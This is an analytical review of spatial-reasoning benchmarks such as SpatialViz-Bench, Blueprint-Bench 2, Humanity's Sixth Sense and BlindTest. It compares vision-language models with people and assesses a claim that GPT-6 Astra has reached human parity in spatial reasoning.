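| Task | Benchmark | People | Best model | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a flat figure | SpatialViz-Bench | 90.0% | 62.5% (o1) | 58% |
| | Spatial-DISE | 78.1% | 47.8% (InternVL3-38B) | 43% |
| Rotating a solid | SpatialViz-Bench | 79.2% | 40.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 28% |
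| | Spatial-DISE | 82.0% | 51.4% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 46% |
| Unfolding a punched sheet | SpatialViz-Bench | 93.8% | 43.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27% |
| | Spatial-DISE | 76.8% | 37.2% (SpaceOm) | 24% |
| Choosing the net of a cube | SpatialViz-Bench | 75.0% | 34.2% (o1) | 18% |
| Folding a net into a cube | SpatialViz-Bench | 72.9% | 40.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 33% |
| | Spatial-DISE | 86.6% | 56.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Doubao-1.5-thinking) | 51% |
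| Projecting a solid | SpatialViz-Bench | 87.5% | 49.0% (o1) | 38% |
| | Spatial-DISE | 81.1% | 37.1% (Doubao-1.5-VL) | 22% |

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Picking the best of more than 25 models for each row also favours the models, since some will do well by luck. Spatial-DISE has only about 23 questions on rotating flat figures, so the result in that row is especially uncertain.

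Unfolding a punched sheet was hard for models in both Spatial-DISE and SpatialViz-Bench. Results on the other tasks varied more. Folding a net into a cube was people's best task in Spatial-DISE but one of people's worst in SpatialViz-Bench, which suggests that readers can't tell much from a task's name about how hard its questions are.

The wrong options may explain some of the differences. In SpatialViz-Bench, some wrong options in the questions about rotating solids are mirror images, which have the same number of blocks as the right answer. In Spatial-DISE, where models did better, the generated wrong options have a block added, removed or moved, so a test-taker could reject some of them by counting blocks. On the SpatialViz-Bench questions, a text-only model scored 35.0% without the images, above both o1 (28.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.5%), so neither showed any sign of being able to rotate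 solids. Cai and colleagues reran the benchmark with other models and also found that those models had much more trouble rotating solids than flat figures.

Asking models to write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, lowered the SpatialViz-Bench scores of most open models. InternVL3-78B, for example, fell from 32.3% to 29.8%. Models generally scored below people, but Spatial-DISE has one exception. On questions about assembling parts into a whole, Doubao-1.5-thinking scored 62% and people scored 61%. Huang and colleagues observed that the model compared edges, angles and connection points step by step, while people found these questions slow and tiring.

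Training on similar questions raised scores mainly on the trained tasks. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about three-dimensional objects. Its score rose from 30% to 70% on folding nets into cubes and from 33% to 66% on rotating solids. On punched sheets, which the training set did not include, it rose only from 18% to 22%, and on rotating flat figures it fell from 39% to 35%. These weak results on the flat versions suggest that the model did not learn a general ability to rotate or fold.

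### Cube nets in 2026

Newer models have done better on at least one type of cube-net question. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 900 computer-generated items, 300 of them about cube nets. The model sees a net with lettered faces, one of them highlighted, and must name the face that will be opposite the highlighted one on the folded cube. GPT-5.5 scored 59.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.3%, and 30 people averaged 80.8% on a sample of 20 items. Guessing among the five other faces would give 20%, so GPT-5.5 covered about 65% of the distance from chance to the human score.

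Identifying which faces of a net end up opposite each other is simpler than picking out the right drawing of the folded cube, because the test-taker doesn't need to work out how the patterns are oriented. A model can also answer many of these questions without simulating a fold, by applying the rule that faces in a straight row of the net end up opposite each other if there is exactly one face between them. For example, if a net has a row A, B, C, D with E above B and F below it, then A is opposite C, B is opposite D, and E is opposite F.

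The test conditions may have understated what the models can do. Lin switched off their reasoning and limited answers to 128 tokens for GPT-5.5 and 64 for Claude Sonnet 5, while people had unlimited time and could zoom in but not sketch. In a separate run on 30 cube-net items, the models also wrote out a derivation. This did not consistently help, with GPT-5.5 scoring 50.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 scoring 63.3%. But with so few items, neither model's change in score is distinguishable from chance, and a short written derivation may be less useful than the models' normal reasoning.

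### How far an object has turned

Most rotation questions only require a test-taker to recognize the same object at a new angle. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested whether models can also judge the size of the turn. They used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5°, and left out objects such as plain vases that look the same from all sides. If two photographs show the object at angles a₁ and a₂, the size of the turn is

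θ = min(|a₁ − a₂|, 360° − |a₁ − a₂|)

OR-Bench has 2,109 questions in eight tasks. It measures an object's rotation between two photographs as the smaller of the two possible angles, so an object at 350° in one and 20° in the other has turned by 30°, not 330°. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had the highest average of the 12 models. Five people each answered a sample of 628 questions.

| Task | Chance | GPT-5.4 | People |
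|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Is the turn below, equal to or above 90°? | 33.3% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Choose the exact angle from nine | 11.1% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Give the exact angle without options | 11.1% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Find a named view, such as the left side | 33.3% | 75.9% | 100.0% |
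| Which of two pairs shows the larger turn? | 33.3% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Choose the view after a described turn | 25.0% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

The near-perfect score on the first task is weaker evidence about rotation than it seems. When the object hadn't turned, both images were the same file, so a model could answer by checking whether the two pictures were identical. The comparison with 90° is better evidence, and GPT-5.4 scored only 7 points above chance on it.

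People found exact angles hard too, but their mistakes were usually close, such as 45° for 30°. Three open models that Wang and colleagues examined in detail answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 92% of the time, although these were correct for only a third of the questions. They gave these answers even more often without the images. The models mostly answered 90° whatever the size of the turn, so rounding to the nearest of the three angles doesn't explain the pattern.

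The models' scores on exact angles depend little on judging rotation. The nine angles appear equally often, so a model that recognizes identical images and answers 90° to everything else would get two of the nine right, or 22.2%. GPT-4o-mini and three of the open models got exactly this score when choosing from the nine options. GPT-5.4 was less extreme, with 69% of its answers on the three common angles and 29% on 90° alone, and it scored well above 22.2%.

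The models could use at most 32 tokens per answer, which left no room for written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tested three small open models with a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning. The models' average scores across the eight tasks changed by less than 1 point for two models and fell by 3 points for the third. GPT-5.4 might benefit more from reasoning at length, so its scores here are best read as results for quick answers.

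The models' internal features contained some information about angles that their answers did not reflect. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to read the size of a turn from the features that three open models use to produce an answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers at classifying a turn as small, medium or large. For exact angles, the probes scored only about 1 point higher, so the finer information seems to be mostly absent from those features or hard to read from them.

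The researchers then trained a small decoder to read the rough size of the turn from the vision encoder's features and add it to the prompt as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on small, medium and large turns from 40.7% to 66.7%. Its average over all eight tasks rose from 46.8% to 58.0%, above GPT-5.4's 54.4%. When the prompt gave the true range instead, the average reached 65.3%, still well below the human score of 81.8%. Knowing roughly how far an object has turned helps a lot but doesn't solve the tasks that require an exact angle or a new view.

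### Projection, completion and hidden blocks

Projection questions for neural networks go back at least to SPARE3D, a 2020 dataset with more than 10,000 questions about line drawings of solids seen from three directions. The newer PURESPACE uses abstract solids built from stacked layers with right-angled outlines. Its tasks are to recognize a solid after a 45° rotation, choose its top view, and choose the piece that would complete it into a cube. The wrong options come from unrelated solids in the easy version, while in the hard version they come from the original solid with one corner of one layer moved.

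| Task | GPT-4o: easy, hard | GPT-5: easy, hard | People: easy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 37.4%, 33.9% | 40.3%, 31.0% | 96.9%, 90.6% |
| Projection | 35.7%, 57.3% | 39.3%, 43.6% | 100.0%, 99.4% |
| Completion | 35.8%, 42.3% | 36.4%, 29.0% | 94.4%, 92.5% |

The human scores come from 16 people and 60 questions. People did slightly worse on the hard questions. The models, from 2024 and 2025, showed no clear relation between difficulty and accuracy, and GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on hard projection questions than on easy ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack a coherent way of solving the problems.

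A model could also answer the hard questions by comparing the options with each other and ignoring the solid in the question. Each wrong option differs from the original solid in one place, so it probably has a feature that the other three options lack, and the right answer is the option without such a feature. This would be harder in the rotation task, where options can show solids from two different angles, and GPT-4o did worse on the hard rotation questions. A no-image control would show how much this shortcut matters.

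Li and colleagues also trained small image-matching networks on one task at a time. Unlike VLMs, these networks process only images, so their results show what a system can learn without a written question.

| Trained on | Rotation: easy, hard | Projection: easy, hard | Completion: easy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 96.6%, 85.0% | 34.1%, 21.2% | 22.5%, 27.1% |
| Projection | 23.8%, 23.2% | 99.8%, 99.8% | 70.3%, 67.1% |
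| Completion | 26.1%, 25.9% | 25.9%, 17.8% | 99.8%, 98.5% |

Most of the networks fell to around the 25% chance level on tasks they hadn't trained on, so a near-perfect score on one task didn't require a general grasp of the solid's shape. The network trained on projection was the exception, scoring about 70% on completion. The missing piece has the same cut surfaces as the original solid, so the layout the network learned to match in top views may also help it find the piece. Training on completion didn't help with projection.

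StateSight tests whether models can infer what a flat drawing hides, though it has no projection task as such. In 300 of its items, the model sees a tower of blocks drawn at an angle and must count all the blocks, including hidden ones that support others. GPT-5.5 scored 33.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 18.7% and people scored 68.8%. The models often left out the hidden supports in their written answers.

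The relatively low human score might partly reflect the ambiguity of projection. In a drawing at this angle, a column two blocks high can completely hide a single block diagonally behind it. If any of the items contain such a block, the picture fits more than one total, and a careful person could get the "wrong" answer. People also scored only 64.3% on StateSight's remaining task, counting connected regions in a grid, which involves no hidden parts. GPT-5.5 scored 28.3% on that task and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 7.3%.

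### Disagreement about the cause of the errors

Explanations of why models fail differ between benchmarks. Huang and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers from four models and attributed 145 to reasoning, 35 to perception and 20 to misunderstanding the question. The reasoning errors included treating neighbouring faces of a cube as opposite ones and losing track of layers in a folded sheet. In *StateSight*, Lin attributed 72 of 116 wrong answers to misreading or wrongly reconstructing the image and 41 to faulty reasoning. The *SpatialViz-Bench* paper attributes failures more to perception and the mental transformation of objects than to high-level reasoning.

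Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. Huang and colleagues count a failed mental rotation or fold as a reasoning error, while the *SpatialViz-Bench* paper treats transformation as separate from high-level reasoning. The evidence for sorting errors this way is also thin. In Spatial-DISE, an AI model did much of the sorting, with human inspection. The prompt for proprietary models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash asked only for the letter of the answer, which gives a judge little basis for deciding whether the model misread the picture or made a mistake afterwards.

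Li and colleagues conclude that the main problem is visual perception. They trained a separate network to convert the picture of a solid into exact measurements of its layers. A language model then identified which view the question required, a graphics program drew that view, and a VLM compared the drawing with the options. With this help, GPT-4o's average score rose from 36.3% to 97.4% on easy questions and from 44.5% to 87.6% on hard ones.

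The gain is large, but the graphics program both corrected GPT-4o's perception and carried out the rotation or projection, so the model only had to match similar pictures. The same gain would appear if GPT-4o had read the solid correctly but failed to transform it. A better test would give the model the measurements without the finished drawing, so that it still had to do the transformation itself.

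## Whether the strongest models have closed the gap

Most of the reported gaps in rotation and folding are for models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may have narrowed them. According to Sina's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026), Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote on X on 6 September 2026 that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that GPT-6 Astra had ended that lead.

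Earlier the same day, the independent researcher @spicylemonade reported that Astra answered every question correctly in the researcher's own spatial reasoning evaluation. Previous language models had always made mistakes on these questions. The researcher concluded that the problem of vision in language models was completely solved.

Getting from this result to Power's conclusion takes three premises:

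1. Astra answered every question in the evaluation correctly.
2. It would do about as well on new questions of the same kinds.
3. Those kinds of question cover spatial reasoning in general.

The researcher's post supports the first premise. The second depends on the number of questions, which Sina's report doesn't give. For a perfect score on n questions, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n / (n + 3.84), which is 72% for 10 questions and 96% for 100. The report also doesn't give a human score, but this matters less because nobody can beat a perfect score on the same questions.

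The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Sina's report has no list of tasks to support it. Correct answers to questions that every earlier model got wrong are good evidence of progress, but people could still be far ahead on other spatial tasks. Published benchmarks are a better way to find out whether they are.

### Floor plans from photographs

The best published support for parity comes from Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) produces a floor plan of an apartment from about 20 interior photographs. By late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 0.586, the same as the human score. Gemini 4 Argon had scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 0.512, and GPT-6 Astra, the model in Power's claim, 0.497.

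The scoring treats each plan as a graph, with rooms as points and doorways as links. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of links shared by the agent's plan and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the hall of an apartment has doors to the kitchen, bedroom, bathroom and living room, and the agent gets the first three right but connects the living room to the kitchen instead. The plans share three of five distinct links, so the similarity is 0.6.

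Another 20% of the score compares how many doors each room has. The rest covers the overall density of connections (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and orientation (5%). Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* explains that a fixed formula computes the score, without an AI judge or any comparison of the drawings as images. Andon Labs then rescales the result so that a random baseline gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1.

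Agents have to match doorways and furniture across photographs to do well, so the benchmark does test whether they can combine views. But its scoring is lenient about geometry. None of the six parts measures room size, although the task asks for relative sizes. The formula also ignores rotation and reflection, so an agent could swap left and right throughout the apartment without losing points. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the ability to tell a shape from its mirror image, which was the whole difficulty in Shepard and Metzler's experiment.

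The human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. If scores varied between apartments with a standard deviation of 0.2, a plausible figure, the average of 12 would have a standard error of 0.2 / √12 ≈ 0.06 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.70, which would include the scores of all four leading models. The 12 apartments could also be easier or harder than the rest. Comparing humans and models on the same 12 would remove that problem.

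Agents work through the 50 apartments in order and keep a notepad from one to the next. The best agents use it to record what apartments tend to look like, which probably helps them guess connections that the photographs don't show clearly. This isn't an unfair advantage over people, who also know from experience that a bathroom is more likely to open off a hall than off a kitchen. But some of the score may come from knowledge of apartments, and a run without photographs would show how much.

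Progress has been quick. On the first version of *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), introduced in September 2025, most models did no better than a random baseline and people were well ahead. The second version appeared in May 2026, and a straight line through the scores of its record-setting models rises by 0.04 a month. The line fits well (R² = 0.85), though a good fit is easier to get because records can only go up. Newer models don't always score higher than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, below the 0.245 of the older Opus 4.7.

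### Furniture, machine parts and house plans

A test with flat-pack furniture shows a similar rise. GPT-6 Astra identified the assembly mistake from one photograph of a partly assembled IKEA product about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model of November 2025, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). This task is closer to everyday spatial judgement than a floor plan is, because the model has to work out a three-dimensional structure from a flat picture and compare it with the correct one. The article gives no human score, and a careful person could score well above 80%.

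OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% on a modified version of the benchmark. In computer-aided design (CAD), engineers define a part by exact dimensions and operations, such as stretching a flat outline into a solid. The announcement lists BenchCAD under professional work but doesn't describe its questions or give a human score. CAD work requires getting a solid's shape right, but a designer can do some of it from written measurements alone, so the 95.9% is weak evidence about how well Astra sees.

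Architectural drawing is more clearly related to projection, because plans and elevations are projections of a building. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher (2026) gave 13 models sketches of a simple house and had them draw the construction documents. Gallagher, who has a background in architecture, found Claude Opus 5.5 the strongest. With skilled guidance, it could draw simple buildings well enough for a permit application, whereas the best models of spring 2026 had produced crude, cartoonish drawings. This is one expert's judgement of guided work, and a drafter can produce much of a drawing by following conventions, but the result suggests that the low projection scores of 2025 models are out of date.

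### Games on a flat grid

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses from up to seven actions, and must discover the rules and the goal. The score combines how many levels the player completes with how many actions it takes, and matching the human baseline gives 100%.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who finished. This is a fairly demanding standard because it excludes anyone who got stuck. Astra scored 99.9% in its best run. In another run, at its maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

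Both runs used a harness (the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions) that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between steps. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%. The higher figure is arguably the better comparison with people, who also remember what they were just thinking, but the 37-point difference shows how much these scores depend on memory.

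Some of the games involve spatial transformations. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the player turns a symbol until it matches a target, and another in which the player moves shapes and mirror lines so that the reflections land in the right place. Astra's results are therefore good evidence of skill at two-dimensional rotation and reflection.

Grid-based tasks have little to do with seeing a three-dimensional scene. A grid has no depth, no camera and no half-hidden objects seen at an angle, and every cell has exact coordinates. Astra used these coordinates in its own shorthand notes, one of which recorded that the player was at (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west. With accurate notes like this, a model can plan by calculation, much as someone can solve a paper-folding problem from coordinates without picturing the sheet.

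### A three-dimensional maze

MazeBench, which Jonathan and David Pappas released in July 2026, is three-dimensional. The player collects 100 gems by exploring a world of 256 connected rooms with lifts, bridges and springs. Zeng and colleagues ran Astra in two harnesses, OpenAI's standard coding tool, Codex, and their own, Schema. Schema has the model write a program that represents the game, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan.

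| Player | Gems | Rooms visited | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 people on the leaderboard | 29 (median) | 137 (median) | 65,876 (mean) |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 23 | 113 | 20,673 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Schema | 33 | 139 | 27,819 |

Astra's 23 gems in Codex are weak evidence that people are still ahead. That run had less than a third as many actions as the leaderboard's top players averaged, and a typical person would probably do worse than those players. In Schema, Astra beat the top players' median with fewer than half as many actions.

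Astra also played a text version, in which characters stand for the contents of each room, so it didn't have to interpret a picture. The results, which concern exploring and remembering a three-dimensional world, give some support to Power's claim about reasoning, provided the model has the right harness. They don't show whether Astra could do the same from images.

### What fits, what is in reach and what others can see

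The clearest evidence against Power's claim comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which tests what people infer from photographs and short videos. Overall, people scored 93.1% and Astra 53.6%. Only part of that gap is about space, since many of the questions concern people's intentions, social roles, or what happened before the picture was taken. On the physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9% and Astra again scored 53.6%. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 44.9%.

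This category has four parts. The scores below are for the highest reasoning setting tested for each model.

| Question type | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden or out of sight | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| What fits or would work | 56% | 56% | 34% |
| What the scene looks like from elsewhere | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| What is within reach | 22% | 59% | 52% |

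Astra's 22% stands out, but the percentages suggest that this part has only about 27 questions. If so, Astra answered about 6 correctly, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 41%, and Opus 5.5 answered about 16 correctly, with an interval of about 41% to 75%. Opus 5.5 is probably better than Astra at judging reach, and both are probably far below people, although the human score for this part alone isn't published.

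*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), published by Elorian, which built the benchmark with Scale AI, gives examples that all three models got wrong in each of three attempts. In one, the picture shows a striped flag and the question is which way the wind is blowing. It is blowing towards the camera, but the models answered right to left across the picture. In another, the question is whether two more books would fit on a library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but the models answered that there was too little space. Other examples depend less on geometry, such as one about whether the people around an aircraft are visitors or crew.

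Misjudged sizes accounted for 62% of the wrong answers about what fits and 56% of those about reach. Letting models crop, zoom and run code helped with many kinds of question, and reduced the number of wrong answers across four combinations of model and harness from 944 to 759. But mistakes in which a model took an overlap in the picture for a real alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101. The best combination, Astra in Codex, scored 59.3% on the 388 tasks in this trial.

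The benchmark's design accounts for part of the human score. Reviewers kept only 522 of 3,466 draft tasks, and each one needed unanimous agreement on the answer, which removed most questions that people disagree on. An answer has to meet every point in the marking scheme, but the scheme averages only 1.4 points per task, so strict marking can't explain a gap of 41 percentage points. The choice of judge doesn't seem to matter much either, since two AI judges from other companies agreed with Claude Opus 5, which marked the answers, on more than 95% of them.

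Astra can get a perfect score on one person's spatial questions and miss nearly half of another set that most people find easy. It also has a large shortfall on SSoN, the test of spotting the altered view of a room. These results show that the third premise of Power's argument is false.

### How much has changed since GPT-5

The evaluation by Cai and colleagues is a useful baseline for measuring change because it gives every model the same instructions and puts eight benchmarks on one chance-adjusted scale. GPT-5, from August 2025, averaged 43.1 and people averaged 86.4, so the best model at the time was about halfway from guessing to the human score.

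The gap between GPT-5 and people varied widely across benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about the same as people on CoreCognition, a test of basic concepts that children acquire early (78.5 against 79.1), but far lower on MMSI-Bench (20.1 against 96.3). Cai and colleagues sorted the tasks into six abilities and rated GPT-5 close to human level on two, estimating measurements and judging relations within the camera's view. It was well behind on the others, which include reconstructing an object's shape, perspective taking, and folding or assembling things.

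These results date from October 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. On the physical and spatial questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) scored 26.5%, Opus 5 (July) scored 35.0%, and Opus 5.5 (September) scored 44.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.3%, and its GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.8%.

Models are changing so fast that a large gap measured on a 2025 model is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The low scores on unfolding punched sheets, judging how a camera moved and estimating distance from several views all come from older or smaller models, so the same limit applies to them. The newer tests of cube nets and angles of rotation have a different weakness, because they gave models little or no room to reason.

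Even the scores for Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Given how quickly scores on Blueprint-Bench 2 have risen, a newer model may well pass the human score. The gap in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is much larger and would probably take more than one release to close.

### Where parity holds

Power's claim is right about some spatial tasks and wrong about others, and for a third group nobody can tell from the published scores.

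| Task | Standing in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which rooms connect, from photographs | Parity for the best model | Blueprint-Bench 2, with a small human sample |
| Moving, turning and reflecting shapes on a flat grid | Parity or better | ARC-AGI-3, with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
| Exploring a three-dimensional world described in text | At or above the median of top players | MazeBench, with the Schema harness |
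| Simple relations from the camera's viewpoint | Probably parity | Scores above 90% on Ropedia Xperience 2, which has no human score |
| Noticing that an object has moved or turned between views | Clear gap | SSoN |
| Judging fit, reach and what is visible from elsewhere | Clear gap | Humanity's Sixth Sense |
| Unfolding a punched sheet, rotating or projecting a solid, judging how a camera moved | Unknown | Human comparisons use older models or restrict reasoning |

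The evidence that models match humans is strongest on tasks that a model can turn into a graph or a list of coordinates. Models clearly trail humans on tasks that require judging depth, size or angle from a photograph. Filling in the unknown row would be fairly easy, since the questions and human scores already exist and someone only needs to run the newest models on them with enough tokens to reason.

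## The case that models fail to see

An obvious explanation for why models still trail people on photographs is that they don't see them well enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. To answer a spatial question, a model needs accurate positions, shapes and depths.
2. Models misread these even in simple pictures, when the question requires almost no reasoning.
3. Models do better when the same facts reach them as text.
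4. So their main deficit is in perception.

Most benchmark questions require accurate positions, though "left of" depends only on the order of two objects, which may be why models handle it well. The claims about simple pictures and about text are empirical. Even if both are true, the conclusion follows only if text helps by fixing perception and not in some other way.

### Circles, lines and letters

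Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) took the idea for the best-known test of simple pictures, described in *Vision language models are blind*, from eye exams. They asked four models seven kinds of question about lines, circles, squares and letters drawn on plain backgrounds. They expected people to score 100%.

| Task in BlindTest | Chance | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
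|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 91% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33% | 49% | 58% |

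The models averaged 58% overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 78%. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether models scored low because they misunderstood the questions. When they moved the shapes apart and kept the wording the same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. The model had to count the same number of shapes either way, so the difficulty came from the overlap.

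Some of the mistakes seem to come more from learned associations than from poor vision. All four models were at least 83% accurate with five overlapping circles, but three of them fell to nearly zero with six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted the circles in a picture with more than five, it answered "5" 99.7% of the time. The circles were in two rows, like the Olympic rings, and the model was probably giving the number it associated with the logo instead of counting.

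Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later model, scored 72.8% on BlindTest. The version that reasons at length before answering scored 71.6%, so the extra reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

"Vision Language Models Are Blind" itself reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with its title. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the image features of two small open models. The probes could tell whether two circles overlapped, and how many times two lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy, both before and after the layer that converts the features for the language model. The researchers also compared two models that share a vision encoder but have language models of very different sizes, and the one with the larger language model was much better at naming the circled letter. "Blind" is therefore a fair description of the answers but not of the encoder, at least on these tasks. The case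 that the models fail to see then depends on counting the language model's processing of the features as part of seeing.

### Puzzles for children

Harder visual tests have also produced large gaps between people and models. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites BLINK, a 2024 benchmark of classic computer-vision problems, on which people scored 95.7% and the leading models scored far lower. The paper's own benchmark has 388 questions of 22 types, modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. It excludes pictures that require much reading or cultural knowledge, and two experts had to agree on every answer.

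Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, all at their highest reasoning settings.

| Task in BabyVision | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Find the identical figure | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
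| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Work out a folded sheet | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Match an object to its shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| Choose the view of a solid from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Both models did far better at continuing a logical pattern, or at working out how a solid looks from another side, than at finding two identical figures. This favours the perception account, because if weak reasoning were the main problem, the puzzles that need the most reasoning should be the hardest. But each type has only about 18 questions on average, and following a line through a tangle takes more than seeing it, because the model has to keep track of which line it is on.

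Chen and colleagues think that models lose detail by putting shapes into words. In one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro had to find the piece that fitted a gap. It described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", which was too vague to identify the right contour. It also switched from one line to another where they crossed.

If having to answer in words limits the models, drawing the answer might help. The team gave 280 of the questions to three image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best, NanoBanana-Pro, got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the maze or line-following puzzles. The comparison is loose because different systems answered in words, but it gives no sign that drawing alone solves the problem.

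The comparison with children is the benchmark's most striking result but also one of its weakest. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, answered 20 of the questions. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points, or about four questions, below the six-year-olds. *KidVis* (2026) also reports a substantial gap between 20 models and children aged six and seven on elementary visual tasks.

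### Letters and squares

Copying a picture requires even less reasoning than a children's puzzle. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), models had to transcribe fifteen 15-by-15 grids of filled and empty cells. One version of each grid used text characters to show which cells were filled, and the other used black squares. Both versions were images, so the models had to see the grid in each case.

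With characters, Claude and ChatGPT got about 91% of the cells right and Gemini got 84%. With squares, all three scored between 60% and 73%. Those scores are worse than they sound, because between 10.7% and 41.8% of the cells in each grid were filled, so a model that called every cell empty would score between 58% and 89%, depending on the grid. The F1 score is more informative because it gives no credit for cells correctly left empty. From characters to squares, it fell by 34 to 54 points, to between 29% and 39%.

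BlindTest has a similar result. GPT-4o correctly counted the rows and columns of a grid 26% of the time when the grid was empty and 53% of the time when every cell contained a word.

Fifteen grids is a small sample, but this is the best evidence that models misread positions when the task requires no reasoning. The models could locate characters in an image fairly well, so it is the positions of things that don't look like text that they misjudge.

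### Where the detail might disappear

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a loss of this kind is built into current models. Their evidence comes from the Turing Eye Test, which has 490 images of four kinds: words hidden in the overall pattern of a detailed scene, distorted 3D captchas, dot patterns like those in tests for colour blindness, and Chinese characters fused together. They tested 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1. No model got more than 2.5% of any kind right on the first try. With 32 tries per image, the best score on any kind was 5%.

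Their explanation divides the loss of visual information into two parts:

total loss ≤ encoding gap + projection gap

The encoding gap is the information that the vision encoder fails to capture. The projection gap is the information that can't be recovered after the connecting layer converts the features into the language model's format. Gao and colleagues assume that this conversion brings the features of pictures with the same description but different geometry closer together. Suppose one picture shows two circles touching and another shows them very slightly apart. If both pictures end up with identical features, the language model has to give the same answer for both when asked whether the circles touch, so it will be wrong about one of them however much it reasons.

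The logic is sound, but the assumption needs evidence. A system can often tell features apart even when they are close together. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes that did so for both circles and crossing lines, even after the conversion, yet Gao and colleagues cite crossing lines as an example of information that doesn't survive.

Gao and colleagues also trained different parts of the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three kinds of image from their test.

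| Part trained | Hidden words | 3D captchas | Dot patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Connecting layer only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |

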